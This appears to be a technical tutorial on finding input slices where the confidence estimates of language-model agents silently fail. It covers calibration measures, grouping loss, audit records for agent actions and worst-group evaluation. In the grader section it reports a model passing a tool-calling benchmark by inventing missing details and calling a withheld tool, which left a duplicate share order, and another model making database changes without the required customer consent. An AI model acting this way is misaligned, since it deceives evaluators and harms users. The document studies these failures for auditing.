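# Slice Discovery for Finding Where Uncertainty Estimates Silently Fail

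## How a good average can hide confident errors

Slice discovery methods find groups of inputs on which a machine-learning system does worse than its overall figures suggest. A slice is any subset of inputs that share a property someone can describe, such as "questions about drug doses" or "file deletions in a shared folder", and slices may overlap. Many of these methods look for slices with a high error rate, but they can also look for slices where the system's uncertainty estimates are wrong. An uncertainty estimate here is the probability, given with each prediction, that the prediction is correct. People and programs use it to decide what to check, so when it is too high, errors go through unchecked.

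This problem has practical consequences for language-model agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions in a software environment, such as running commands, editing records and sending messages. Some agents predict what an action will do before they take it. This is called a consequence prediction, and the component that makes it, often itself a language model, is called a world model. *GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models make these predictions. The model receives the history of an interaction and one final action, and predicts the environment's response. A grader then compares the prediction with what the environment returned when the researchers executed the action.

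Now suppose the agent also states its confidence in each prediction. It proposes to delete a folder, predicts that twelve files will disappear and nothing else will change, and gives that prediction a confidence of 0.90. An operator can let the agent go ahead when its confidence is 0.70 or above and require it to ask a person when it is lower. The agents trained in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) already write a similar number after every action, but that number is the chance that the whole task will eventually succeed, not the chance that one action will have the predicted effect. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, defines calibration separately for single steps and for whole trajectories (a trajectory is the full sequence of actions and responses in one attempt), because good calibration at each step does not guarantee good calibration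 for the whole attempt.

### The basic measures

The outcome of a prediction is 1 if a stated grader marks it correct and 0 otherwise. The residual is the outcome minus the confidence. A single residual is little evidence of miscalibration, since a prediction at 0.90 always has a residual of either +0.10 or −0.90. Over many predictions, a negative average residual means overconfidence and a positive one means underconfidence.

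A system is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, at every confidence value it uses. For example, 80% of the predictions it marks 0.8 are correct. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that this is a weak requirement. A model that always reports 0.7 and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated. The usual summary measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence across bins, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. Anyone can push ECE towards zero by giving every prediction the overall accuracy as its confidence.

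The Brier score is the mean of the squared residuals, so lower is better. Its expected value is lowest when each confidence equals the true chance of being correct. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so adding the same amount to all of them leaves it unchanged.

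Developers often do not report even an average calibration figure. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public technical reports and model cards of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration figure in any. Publishing one would be an improvement, but it would not establish whether a model's confidence is safe to act on, as a small worked example shows.

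### Ten thousand predictions at 0.90

An agent makes 10,000 predictions about the consequences of its actions, each with a confidence of 0.90. The actions fall into three slices. Read-only actions, such as listing a directory, change nothing. Named-object actions, such as renaming a file, change only the objects the command mentions. Spillover actions also change objects the command does not mention, as when deleting a folder breaks links in someone else's document.

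| Slice | Predictions | Correct | Accuracy | Confidence | Average residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | 8,000 | 7,600 | 0.95 | 0.90 | +0.05 |
| Named-object | 1,500 | 1,200 | 0.80 | 0.90 | −0.10 |
| Spillover | 500 | 200 | 0.40 | 0.90 | −0.50 |
| All | 10,000 | 9,000 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

The counts are illustrative, but the slices follow a real distinction. Saban and colleagues label their test items by "impact radius," which is whether an action changes no state, only entities it names, or at least one entity it does not name. All 20 models they tested did worst on the last kind. They scored only correctness and did not collect confidences, so their results cannot show whether the models would have been overconfident on those items.

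All the predictions in the example fall in one bin, where accuracy and confidence are both 0.90, so ECE is exactly zero. At 0.90 accuracy, the read-only slice would have 7,200 correct predictions, but it has 400 more. The named-object slice has 150 fewer than it would at that accuracy, and the spillover slice has 250 fewer. The surplus on harmless actions therefore cancels the deficit on the risky ones. Spillover actions make up 5% of the predictions but 30% of the errors, and the operator's rule at 0.70 lets all of them through.

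Good average calibration can hide confident errors whether or not a model is acting as an agent. Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024) point out in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* that a language model could be perfectly calibrated overall while being overconfident about citations to academic papers and underconfident about the capitals of US states. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2026) provides evidence that real models do something similar. Across twelve language models and four benchmarks, miscalibration often varied with the kind of input. But some pairs of model and dataset showed a roughly uniform bias, which an ordinary calibration check would catch.

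### Where the squared error comes from

The example's Brier score is 0.090, because nine in ten predictions contribute 0.10² and one in ten contributes 0.90². A standard identity, which Detommaso and colleagues also use, splits this score into calibration error and the variance of outcomes that remains among predictions with the same confidence. Here the calibration error is 0 and the remaining variance is 0.090. This split doesn't help, because the 0.090 combines errors that nobody could have foreseen with errors that anyone who looked at the type of action could have foreseen.

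A finer split separates the two. Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?*, state it for language-model confidence as part of RADAR, their procedure for repairing and auditing confidence scores. It needs three quantities for each prediction:

- m, the true chance of being correct given all the recorded information about the input;
- q, the average of m over all inputs that received the same original score;
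- s, the confidence the system finally reports, after any rescaling.

The residual is then a sum of three differences, (outcome − m) + (m − q) + (q − s). After squaring and averaging, the cross terms vanish, because each of the first two differences averages to zero once the quantities in the later ones are fixed. That leaves

squared error = average of (outcome − m)² + average of (m − q)² + average of (q − s)².

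The first term is outcome noise, which remains even for the best possible predictor with the same information. The second is grouping loss, which arises because inputs with the same confidence have different true chances of being correct. The third is mapping error, the gap between the reported confidence and the accuracy observed at that score. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gave the first practical way to estimate a lower bound on grouping loss, building on a 2015 decomposition by Kull and Flach. Its example is a calibrated cancer-risk score of 0.6 given both to a subgroup in which everyone has cancer and to one in which 20% do.

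If the type of action is the only information recorded in the agent example, then m is 0.95, 0.80 or 0.40, while q and s are both 0.90.

- Outcome noise: 0.80 × (0.95 × 0.05) + 0.15 × (0.80 × 0.20) + 0.05 × (0.40 × 0.60) = 0.038 + 0.024 + 0.012 = 0.074
- Grouping loss: 0.80 × 0.05² + 0.15 × 0.10² + 0.05 × 0.50² = 0.0020 + 0.0015 + 0.0125 = 0.016
- Mapping error: (0.90 − 0.90)² = 0

The decomposition is therefore 0.090 = 0.074 + 0.016 + 0. The spillover slice contains only 5% of the predictions but accounts for 78% of the 0.016 grouping loss. The total still looks modest because a slice contributes its share of the data times its squared gap. A slice one tenth the size with the same 50-point gap would add about 0.001, which most people would round away.

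The usual remedy for bad confidence is recalibration, which replaces each score with a corrected one, for example by changing every 0.97 to 0.90. This can remove mapping error but not the 0.016, because the correction depends only on the score. All 10,000 predictions have the same score, so they all receive the same new value c. The squared error becomes 0.090 + (c − 0.90)², which is smallest at c = 0.90, the score they already have. Lowering every score to 0.40 would match the accuracy of the spillover slice, but it would raise the total squared error to 0.34 and make predictions for read-only actions underconfident by 55 points. To get below 0.090, the system has to use something besides the score. If it looks up the type of action and reports 0.95, 0.80 or 0.40 accordingly, the squared error drops to 0.074.

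Whether error counts as noise or grouping loss depends on what the records include. Dey and colleagues describe a model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.8 and is right 80% of the time, where all the wrong answers confuse minutes with hours. If the records identify the time-conversion questions, noise is zero and the whole squared error of 0.16 is grouping loss. Without that field, the same 0.16 looks like noise. The 0.016 in the agent example is likewise a minimum. If the 200 correct spillover predictions all concern private folders and the 300 wrong ones shared folders, the apparent noise inside that slice is also grouping loss. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that dividing the data into regions and comparing their accuracies at equal confidence gives a lower bound on grouping loss. Much of slice discovery is a search for the division that makes this bound large.

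The size of the grouping loss varies in practice. Perez-Lebel and colleagues found substantial grouping loss in most of 15 image classifiers tested on paintings, toys, origami and other unusual renditions of familiar objects, and recalibration did not remove it. They found little or none on ordinary photographs like those in the training data. A language model that sorted questions by topic showed the same pattern, with grouping loss on topics absent from its fine-tuning and no sign of it on the others. If this carries over to agents, which is a guess, new tools and unfamiliar environments are the first places to look. Dey and colleagues compared a confidence predictor that had access to a language model's internal activations with a rescaling of the original score fitted to imitate that predictor. On yes-or-no reading questions, the richer predictor's squared error was lower by 0.012 to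 0.017 for all four models, about the size of the loss in the worked example. On a set of science questions, its advantage was clear for only one of the four.

### High error, misplaced confidence and useless warnings

It is easy to run together three complaints about a slice, and they call for different responses.

The spillover slice has a high error rate, with 60% of its predictions wrong. If the agent had given each of these predictions a confidence of 0.40, the error rate would be the same, but the average residual would be zero and the operator's rule would send every one of these actions to a person. The world model would still be weak on this slice, and people would have to spend time reviewing the actions. But the slice would not be a silent failure, which is a slice where accuracy is well below confidence and the uncertainty signal raises no warning. An audit that ranks slices by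 error rate alone would still put this well-flagged slice at the top of its list.

Misplaced confidence is a gap between a slice's average confidence and its accuracy, in either direction and at any level of difficulty. The read-only slice is mildly underconfident, since its accuracy is higher than its average confidence. An easy slice can be overconfident, which is the harmful direction. If its accuracy is 90% and its average confidence is 0.99, errors are ten times as common as the confidence implies, but a search for high-error slices would miss it.

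The remaining complaint is that confidence fails to separate right predictions from wrong ones. In the corrected spillover slice, every prediction has a confidence of 0.40. The slice is calibrated, but the 200 correct predictions have the same score as the 300 wrong ones, so the operator must review all 500 or trust all 500. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) make this problem central to their argument about factual errors in language models in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*. They found AUROC values mostly between 0.70 and 0.85 in published results on factual questions. In their simulation, a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71 has to withhold 52% of its correct answers to reduce its error rate to 5%.

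Confidence scores can also separate correct predictions from wrong ones and still be too high. If the 200 correct spillover predictions had a confidence of 0.95 and the 300 wrong ones 0.85, AUROC within the slice would be a perfect 1. Average confidence would still be 0.89 against an accuracy of 0.40, and the 0.70 threshold would stop none of the predictions. A threshold of 0.90 would stop every error, but someone would have to know to set it for this slice.

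An overall AUROC can also make a system look better than it is. If the three slices are given their correct confidences of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.40, AUROC over all 10,000 predictions rises from 0.5 to about 0.74, inside the range that Yona and colleagues report. Within each slice it is still 0.5, because all of the improvement comes from telling easy types of action from hard ones. Hathidara found a related effect in recorded agent runs. A predictor that used only the step number and output length reached AUROCs of 0.787, 0.855 and 0.799 in three environments, and in two of them it matched or beat the confidence that Hathidara had trained the agent to produce. An overall AUROC mixes task difficulty, position in the attempt and real foresight about how the attempt is going, but only the foresight is much use for deciding whether to trust a particular action.

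### Earlier names for the problem

The problem predates language models. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) gave the name "hidden stratification" to unrecognised subsets within a labelled class that affect how well a model works. Its best-known example is a classifier for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, on chest X-rays. The classifier's AUROC, which measures how well it ranked scans with the condition above scans without it, was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a chest drain and 0.77 for patients without one. Chest drains treat the condition, so the classifier did worst on untreated patients, whose lives were at risk. The overall figure hid this because 80% of the positive scans showed a drain.

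That work measured accuracy without considering confidence. The focus on confident errors comes from another line of research. In *Beat the Machine* (2011), Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost borrowed Donald Rumsfeld's phrase "unknown unknowns" for cases where a model is confident and wrong, and used "known unknowns" for cases where it is already unsure. They noted that the common practice of checking the least certain predictions mainly finds known unknowns. So they paid people to submit web pages that would fool a hate-speech detector, with a larger bonus the more confident the detector was in its mistake. The detector misclassified 27% of the submitted pages, compared with 9% of a random sample spread evenly across confidence levels. A quarter of the errors people found this way, for hate speech and for a second detector of adult content, were made with 100% confidence. The errors also seemed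 to form coherent areas that the model had missed, rather than scattered oddities.

Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, based an algorithm that searches for such errors on the assumption of that clustering. In their example, a classifier trained on black dogs and on white and brown cats learns to classify by colour and confidently labels every white dog a cat. They also state a second assumption, that the available features can distinguish the bad region from the rest. If the data include neither the animals' colour nor a proxy for it, no search will do better than picking cases at random.

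## Turning agent runs into records that can be audited

A search can find a slice only if the data include the features that define it. Besides the agent's log of commands and replies, an audit needs a record of what the agent predicted each command would do and how confident it was.

The basic record is a table with one row per prediction. Each row holds the input (everything the agent had seen up to that point), the action, the predicted effect, the confidence, the outcome, and attributes for grouping rows later. The three rows below, shown as columns to fit the page, come from an imagined agent tidying a team's shared drive.

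| Field | Row 1 | Row 2 | Row 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and step | Task 17, step 2 | Task 17, step 5 | Task 17, step 9 |
| Input | Request and step 1 | Request and steps 1–4 | Request and steps 1–8 |
| Action | List the folder "old" | Rename "plan" to "plan-2025" | Delete the folder "old" |
| Predicted effect | Returns file names; changes nothing | File has new name; nothing else changes | Twelve files disappear; nothing else changes |
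| Confidence | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Observed effect | Twelve names; no change | As predicted | Twelve files gone; three links in a colleague's document broken |
| Outcome | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Residual | +0.03 | +0.15 | −0.90 |
| Action type and tool | Read, file lister | Rename, file mover | Delete, file remover |
| Environment | Shared drive | Shared drive | Shared drive |
| Reversibility | Nothing to undo | Rename back | Restore from bin within 30 days |
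| Predicted reach | None | Named file | Named folder |
| Actual reach | None | Named file | Named folder and one other document |
| Age of evidence | None relied on | 3 steps | 7 steps |

The observed effect has its own line because the outcome depends on how a grader compares that effect with the prediction. A grader that checked only whether the folder was gone would give row 3 an outcome of 1.

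Coding agents already have a working version of such a record. In *ANTE*, Ge, Ruan and colleagues (2026) trained models to write a forecast before every command of whether the test it runs will pass and whether the command will finish without an error. A fixed program then reads both results from the real output. The program can check the forecast because both use the same few values. A command that runs no test, such as a file edit, produces no test result to compare, and nothing checks the one-sentence summary that the agent also writes. A file-management agent needs similarly concrete predictions, such as "twelve files disappear and nothing else changes", because a grader can't do much to check a vague one like "the drive will be tidier".

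The ANTE agents label each forecast "trust" or "abstain" instead of giving the probability that it is right. In training, the penalty for a wrong trusted forecast is q/(1 − q) times the reward for a right one, where q is a target accuracy, so the expected reward for trusting is zero when the probability of being right is q. Abstaining has a fixed penalty too, so trusting becomes the better choice at a threshold below q. The label is enough to decide whether to go ahead, but an audit of residuals needs the probability, and the label doesn't distinguish 0.75 from 0.99 if both are above the threshold.

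### One action, one step or one run

When the agent deletes the folder, its prediction of the effect can be right or wrong, the step can be good or bad, and the whole run can succeed or fail. These results don't always agree. The agent might predict the effect of the deletion perfectly, but the step is still bad if the user wanted to keep the folder. If the agent mistypes a path, reads the error and tries again, the run can succeed even though one step failed.

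The best unit for auditing consequence predictions is the effect of one action, because the environment's response is then evidence about a single prediction. Step success is harder to label because, as *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* points out, it may depend on what happens later. The result of the whole run is often easier to get, but it provides only one label for perhaps fifty actions. Step success and run result are still worth recording in separate columns.

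Multiplying the confidences of a run's steps can give the wrong confidence for the run, even when the agent is calibrated at every step. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* gives a counterexample with two steps, both of which must succeed for the run to succeed. Suppose both steps succeed if a single fair coin flip lands heads, and both fail otherwise. Each step succeeds half the time, so an agent that always reports 0.5 is perfectly calibrated at both. The product is 0.25, but the run succeeds half the time. If instead the first step succeeds on heads and the second on tails, the agent is still calibrated at each step and the product is still 0.25, but the run never succeeds.

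For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂, and correlation ρ between their outcomes,

chance that both succeed = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

When both rates are 0.5, this equals 0.25 + 0.25ρ, which is 0.5 when ρ is 1 and 0 when ρ is −1. Step-level calibration ties average confidence to p₁ and p₂ but does not constrain ρ. Multiplying is safe when each number is the chance that a step succeeds given that all earlier steps did. These chances are 0.5 and 1 with the shared coin, and 0.5 and 0 with the opposed coin.

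The counterexample depends on what counts as a successful step. Suppose a step succeeds only if the run can still succeed afterwards. With the opposed coin, the first step then always fails, because heads makes the second step fail and tails makes the first step itself fail. A confidence of 0.5 in the first step is no longer calibrated, so the counterexample disappears. But nobody can observe this kind of success at the time, so someone has to estimate it, for instance by continuing the run many times from that point. The product rule also assumes that a failed step makes the whole run fail, which is false for agents that retry.

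Steps do depend on each other in practice. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* reports measurements from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. For both models tested, a step was more likely to succeed when every earlier step had succeeded. Multiplying the steps' average success rates therefore understated the chance that every step so far had succeeded, except over the first few steps. An auditor who wants to check confidence in whole runs should have the agent report it separately at early and late steps and compare each report with the final result, since overconfidence may appear only late in the run.

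### Where the confidence comes from

Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, tested three sources of confidence on agents that use tools.

Token probabilities are the probabilities a model assigns to each word or word fragment as it writes. Multiplying them penalises long outputs, so a common alternative is to take their geometric mean. An agent writes many outputs in a run, so scoring the run also requires choosing which words to score and how to combine the turns. Bouchard and Chauhan scored only the words of each action, leaving out the reasoning before it, and found that results depended heavily on whether they used the mean of the turn scores, the minimum, the first or the last.

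Agreement is how similar the runs are when the same task is run again. One measure divides the number of action types that two runs share by the number that appear in either. Another uses a separate model to check whether the two runs reached the same result. This experiment uses three extra runs, so the share that match can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which is coarse for a confidence score.

For self-report, the model reads the run and states the probability that the run succeeded. Or it answers "True" or "False", and the probability it assigns to "True" is used as the confidence. None of the three sources of confidence was reliable for every model and kind of task.

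These scores estimate whether a whole run succeeded, so they must be adapted to score a single predicted effect. The token probability of a command measures how likely the model was to write it, not how likely the command is to work as expected. An agent with two equally good ways to delete a folder may give each a probability of 0.5 and correctly predict what both will do. To measure agreement, it makes more sense to fix the action and resample the forecast. But if the model has no information that other documents link to the folder, every forecast may leave out the broken links, and the forecasts would agree perfectly while all being wrong.

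In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a world model that predicts what a machine-learning program will print, without running it. The model's first token names one of 82 outcomes, either a clean run or a kind of error, and the probability of the most likely outcome is used as the confidence. This confidence is about the predicted result of an action rather than the choice of action. When Ko and colleagues sorted 1,700 held-out programs into fifths by confidence, every part of the prediction they checked matched the real run more often as confidence rose.

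That is evidence of good ordering, not calibration. The confidence also applies only to the kind of error, which the model predicted correctly for 86.4% of the programs. The model matched the printed output for only 77.9%. Confidence that was perfectly calibrated for the kind of error would average 0.864, which is 8.5 points too high for the output. The record should therefore state which part of a prediction the confidence refers to.

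### How a grader can hide a slice

A lenient grader can hide a model's failures in a slice. *Calibration is the Bottleneck* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear case in a benchmark of tool-calling conversations. In some conversations, the user leaves out a required detail, such as how much fuel to put in a car, and the model should ask for it. The benchmark supplies the detail on the next turn whether or not the model asks. Its grader compares the state of the simulated system with a reference, but skips the turn where the model should have asked. A model can therefore make up a value, receive the real one a turn later, call the tool again and pass.

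xLAM-2-8b, a model trained specifically for tool calling, passed 71.8% of all conversations. In the 200 conversations with a missing detail, it passed 65.5% (131) but asked a question at some point in only 19.5% (39), so it passed at least 92 without asking one. It asked on the right turn in 15.5%. Qwen3-8B, a general model of similar size, asked in 84.0% of the same 200 conversations but passed only 36.0%. Someone looking only at the pass rates would conclude that xLAM handled missing details better.

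Zhao and colleagues saw a similar pattern when the benchmark withheld a tool and the model should have declined. xLAM-2-8b declined in 10.0% of these conversations but passed 73.5%. In an audited sample of 78, it called the missing tool in 92.3%. In one simulated case, it tried to buy shares with the missing tool, then called the tool again once the benchmark restored it, which left a duplicate order.

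Zhao and colleagues use "calibration" to mean choosing the right kind of action for the situation. They did not measure confidence, but their grader could hide overconfidence in an audit. Suppose xLAM-2-8b had assigned a probability of 0.65 to handling each missing-detail conversation correctly. The average residual would be about zero under the benchmark's grader. If the grader also required the model to ask a question, accuracy would be at most 0.195 and the average residual would be −0.455 or lower.

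A stricter grader can also be wrong. On airline tasks from a second benchmark, τ²-bench, xLAM-2-8b never matched the reference sequence of actions but passed 16 of 43 tasks. In all 16, the reference contained only lookups, so doing them differently had no effect on the database. Grading by sequence would have turned these harmless differences into a slice of errors. The benchmark's own grader is too lenient in another respect, because it doesn't check for the customer's consent, which the written policy requires before every change to the database. Qwen3-14B obtained consent for 28.8% of its changes in the airline tasks, while 36.4% of the changes were in runs that passed.

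A single outcome column is therefore often not enough. It helps to record separately whether the predicted effect occurred, whether the agent chose the right kind of action, whether it followed the rules and whether the task succeeded. Any of these labels may also be wrong. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) gave agents a calculator that sometimes returned corrupted answers, and had people review the automatic labels. The labels for whether an agent had checked the calculator's answer were the least reliable, with a kappa of 0.29 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Keeping the raw exchange beside each label lets auditors regrade it.

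### Attributes for grouping actions

Seven attributes are a reasonable start for an agent. Most have one version that the agent or operator knows before the agent acts and another that nobody knows until afterwards.

| Attribute | Known before acting | Known only afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Action type | Read, create, rename, delete, send | Kind of change that occurred |
| Tool | Name, version, arguments | Errors and delays |
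| Environment | System, permissions, other users | Changes others made meanwhile |
| Reversibility | Declared way to undo it | Whether undoing restored everything |
| Reach of the state change | Objects expected to change | Objects that changed |
| Step number | Steps taken so far | Total length of the run |
| Age of the evidence | Time since the agent last read the object | Whether the object had changed since |

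A warning can use only information available before the agent acts. Later information can help explain a failure, but it can also produce uninformative slices. For example, if an agent always predicts that nothing unexpected will change, its accuracy on "actions that changed something unexpected" is 0% by definition. Long runs may contain more errors because failing agents keep retrying, but run length can't trigger a warning at step 5 because nobody yet knows how long the run will be. In such cases, an operator can look for an earlier sign of the same problem. Broken links appear only after a folder is deleted, for instance, but the operator can count the documents that link to it before the deletion.

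Reversibility is hard to record accurately. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting models to tools, lets a tool's developer declare whether it only reads, whether it can destroy data, whether repeating a call has any further effect and whether it interacts with outside systems. These declarations are hints and may be inaccurate. If the developer declares nothing, the defaults describe a tool that can write data, destroy it and interact with outside systems. If a record doesn't separate declared values from defaults, a slice that appears to contain dangerous tools may only contain poorly documented ones.

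Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sorted 536 tools into five classes, from R0 for tools that only read to R4 for actions such as sending content to outsiders. Their labels differed from those implied by the tools' own hints for 118 of the 481 tools they could compare. Neither set of labels is a gold standard. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the labels, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had suggested, only 75 of the resulting ratings matched them. The right class can also depend on a tool's arguments. For example, a database query that begins with "SELECT" normally only reads data, but it can call a function that writes data.

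*Revisable by Design* (2026) treats a task's reversibility as fixed by its tools before the task begins. Waghmare and Sufi's file experiments suggest that this is only partly true. Restoring a saved copy brought back the original file but erased edits that another person had made since. The declared reversibility class is still useful for a warning, but the record should have a separate field for the result of any attempt to undo the action.

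Slicing by step number also needs care, because every run has a step 1 but only long runs have a step 40, and those runs may involve harder tasks. A slice of late steps can therefore differ from a slice of early steps in more than position.

### Actions that nobody carried out

Attributes known before acting are available for every action the agent proposes, but nobody observes the outcome of an action that an operator's rule stops. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. In the version studied in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), a decision-maker sees an outcome only when a score reaches a threshold. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the broader difficulty that the data for evaluating a decision system come from that system's own decisions.

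Using only the executed actions can distort a slice's average residual. Suppose a slice contains 100 predictions at 0.80, of which 50 are correct, and 100 at 0.60, of which 60 would be correct. The average residual over all 200 is −0.15. If a rule blocks actions below 0.70, the auditor sees only the first 100, whose average residual is −0.30. Human review also distorts the average, because people reject proposals that look wrong to them, often for reasons the record doesn't contain. The actions they approve may therefore be correct more often than others with the same confidence.

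A gate can also leave the most confident predictions without recorded outcomes. The gate in MLE-World runs a program when the model's confidence is low and usually relies on the prediction when confidence is high, which cut real execution time by 30–40%. But silent failures occur among confident predictions, and many of those predictions are never checked against a real run. The gate also never runs programs that the model predicts will time out, although the model predicts timeouts less accurately than any other outcome.

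One remedy is to replay rejected actions in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment. *Planarian* (2026) describes a system that can save, restore and branch both local and remote state. The copy has to be complete. *DeltaBox* (2026) notes that restoring only the files, or only the memory of running programs, leaves the two inconsistent. Restarting tools from saved files also takes time and memory, so *TimeTravelContainer* (2026) proposes branching a live session instead. Omissions matter even more in an audit. If the copy contains the folder but not the colleague's document, the deletion will appear to have no side effects, and the replay will miss the slice the auditor is looking for. A sandbox also can't show how a real customer would respond to a message.

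Another remedy is to execute a random sample of rejected actions where doing so is harmless. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) explains that every candidate needs some minimum chance of execution, because otherwise a system can score an action too low, never try it and never correct the score. Choosing randomly among actions that have already passed the threshold doesn't help, since those below it still have no chance. An operator can run a rejected directory listing at random but not a rejected deletion, so the evidence comes mostly from the actions with the lowest stakes.

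If the chance of execution is known, the auditor can reweight the outcomes. When 5% of rejected actions run at random, each one that runs stands for 20 rejected actions. The estimate can be very noisy, since a slice with 400 rejected actions would yield only about 20 outcomes, and with an accuracy near 50% the standard error would be about 11 points. Reweighting is impossible when the chance of execution is zero, and unreliable when it depends on things the record leaves out. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) discusses this problem for patients in a coma after cardiac arrest, where doctors' judgements affect whether anyone can observe a recovery. For the uncertain cases, it uses experts' estimates of what would have happened, and it evaluates those cases separately. An agent's operator could do the same, as long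 as estimates and observed outcomes stay in separate columns.

### Rows from the same task

Errors within a task are often correlated. If an agent misreads the structure of a drive at step 3 and relies on that reading for the next twenty steps, one misunderstanding may add twenty wrong predictions to the table. A slice of 500 rows could come from only 50 tasks, with ten rows each. If the correlation between outcomes within a task is 0.3, the usual formula for grouped data divides 500 by 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the slice contains about as much information on its average accuracy as 135 independent rows.

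Each row therefore needs a task identifier, so that later checks can resample whole tasks. Mistakes can also carry over between tasks. An agent with persistent memory may store a guess during one task and treat it as a fact in the next, so the record should also identify the stored notes each action relied on.

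## Measuring uncertainty estimates on groups chosen in advance

Once the records are in one table, an auditor can start with the groups that already look risky, such as deletions, new tools or late steps. Worst-group evaluation means reporting a metric for the worst-scoring group as well as the average.

The practice comes from research on group robustness. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained standard classifiers on three datasets where an irrelevant feature was correlated with the correct label. In Waterbirds, for example, most waterbirds appeared against water and most landbirds against land. Each group combined a true label with a value of the irrelevant feature, such as waterbirds on land.

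| Dataset | Task | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA | Blond or dark hair | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or neither | 82.5% | 65.7% |

The same models were at least 99.9% accurate on their training data, even in the worst group, so the gap appears only on new data.

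The worst group's error rate is also the highest the overall error rate could reach if the mix of groups changed but nothing changed within them, because the overall rate is a weighted average of the group rates. The same holds for the Brier score, but not for AUROC.

The procedure has four steps.

1. List the groups, metrics and thresholds before looking at outcomes. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, did this for a comparison of 51 languages. They fixed the sample, the models, the threshold and the main measure in writing before sending the first request. Groups picked after seeing the errors are often just the ones that had bad luck.
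2. Fix a minimum size. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, report a group's error rate only if the model answered at least 25 of its inputs, while Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, require 30 examples. Both numbers are conventions, but they are about the right size. To show with 95% confidence that a group's error rate is below 10%, an auditor needs at least 29 records even if none contains an error. Smaller groups should appear in the results as unmeasured, since leaving them out makes them look safe.
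3. Compute each metric in each group with an interval. The Wilson interval works well for proportions. For other metrics, an auditor can resample whole tasks many times and take the middle 95% of the results.
4. Report the worst group's name, size, value and interval beside the average. The lowest of many noisy estimates is usually too low, so it needs a correction for the number of groups examined before anyone acts on it.

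### What each measure leaves out

Six measures are useful within a group, and none is enough alone.

| Measure | What it is | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Average residual | Accuracy minus average confidence | Errors in opposite directions that cancel |
| Calibration error | Average size of the gap across confidence bins | The direction of the gap |
| High-confidence error rate | Share wrong among predictions above a threshold | Everything below the threshold |
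| AUROC | How well confidence ranks correct predictions above wrong ones | Whether confidence is too high |
| Share of errors flagged | Share of wrong predictions that trigger a warning | False alarms |
| Coverage of prediction sets | How often a set of possible effects contains the real one | How large the sets are |

The average residual is the best place to start, because its sign shows the direction of the error and it needs no bins. In *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) asked language models whether people in a US survey earned more than $50,000. The ECEs were similar, at 0.20 for the base version of Llama 3 70B and 0.27 for the version trained to follow instructions, but the first was underconfident by 0.07 on average and the second overconfident by 0.22.

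The average residual can also be zero in a badly calibrated group. Suppose half the predictions have a confidence of 0.95 and half 0.65, and 80% of each half are correct. Average confidence and accuracy are both 0.80, but confidence is off by 0.15 in each half, which ECE would detect.

ECE tends to be too high in small groups. Chance pushes the observed accuracy in each bin above or below its true value, and because ECE uses absolute values, deviations in either direction add to the measured error. If an auditor sorts 50 perfectly calibrated predictions, all with confidences near 0.90, into ten bins of five, the expected ECE is about 0.12. With 8,000 such predictions in ten bins of 800, it is less than 0.01. An auditor who compared the two groups would find a calibration problem in the small one that doesn't exist.

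This has distorted real comparisons. *Towards unraveling calibration biases in medical image analysis* (2023) reports that, for images of light and dark skin, cutting the light-skinned test set to the size of the dark-skinned one was alone enough to produce significant differences from the full set in most calibration metrics. One remedy is to compare groups at equal sample sizes. Another is to correct the estimate. In *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries*, Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi (2026) give an example in which a true error of 0.010 produces an average estimate of 0.025, while a true error of 0.045 produces 0.047. Their most effective correction finds the true error that would produce the observed estimate on average. It helps most when the sample is small and the true error is near zero.

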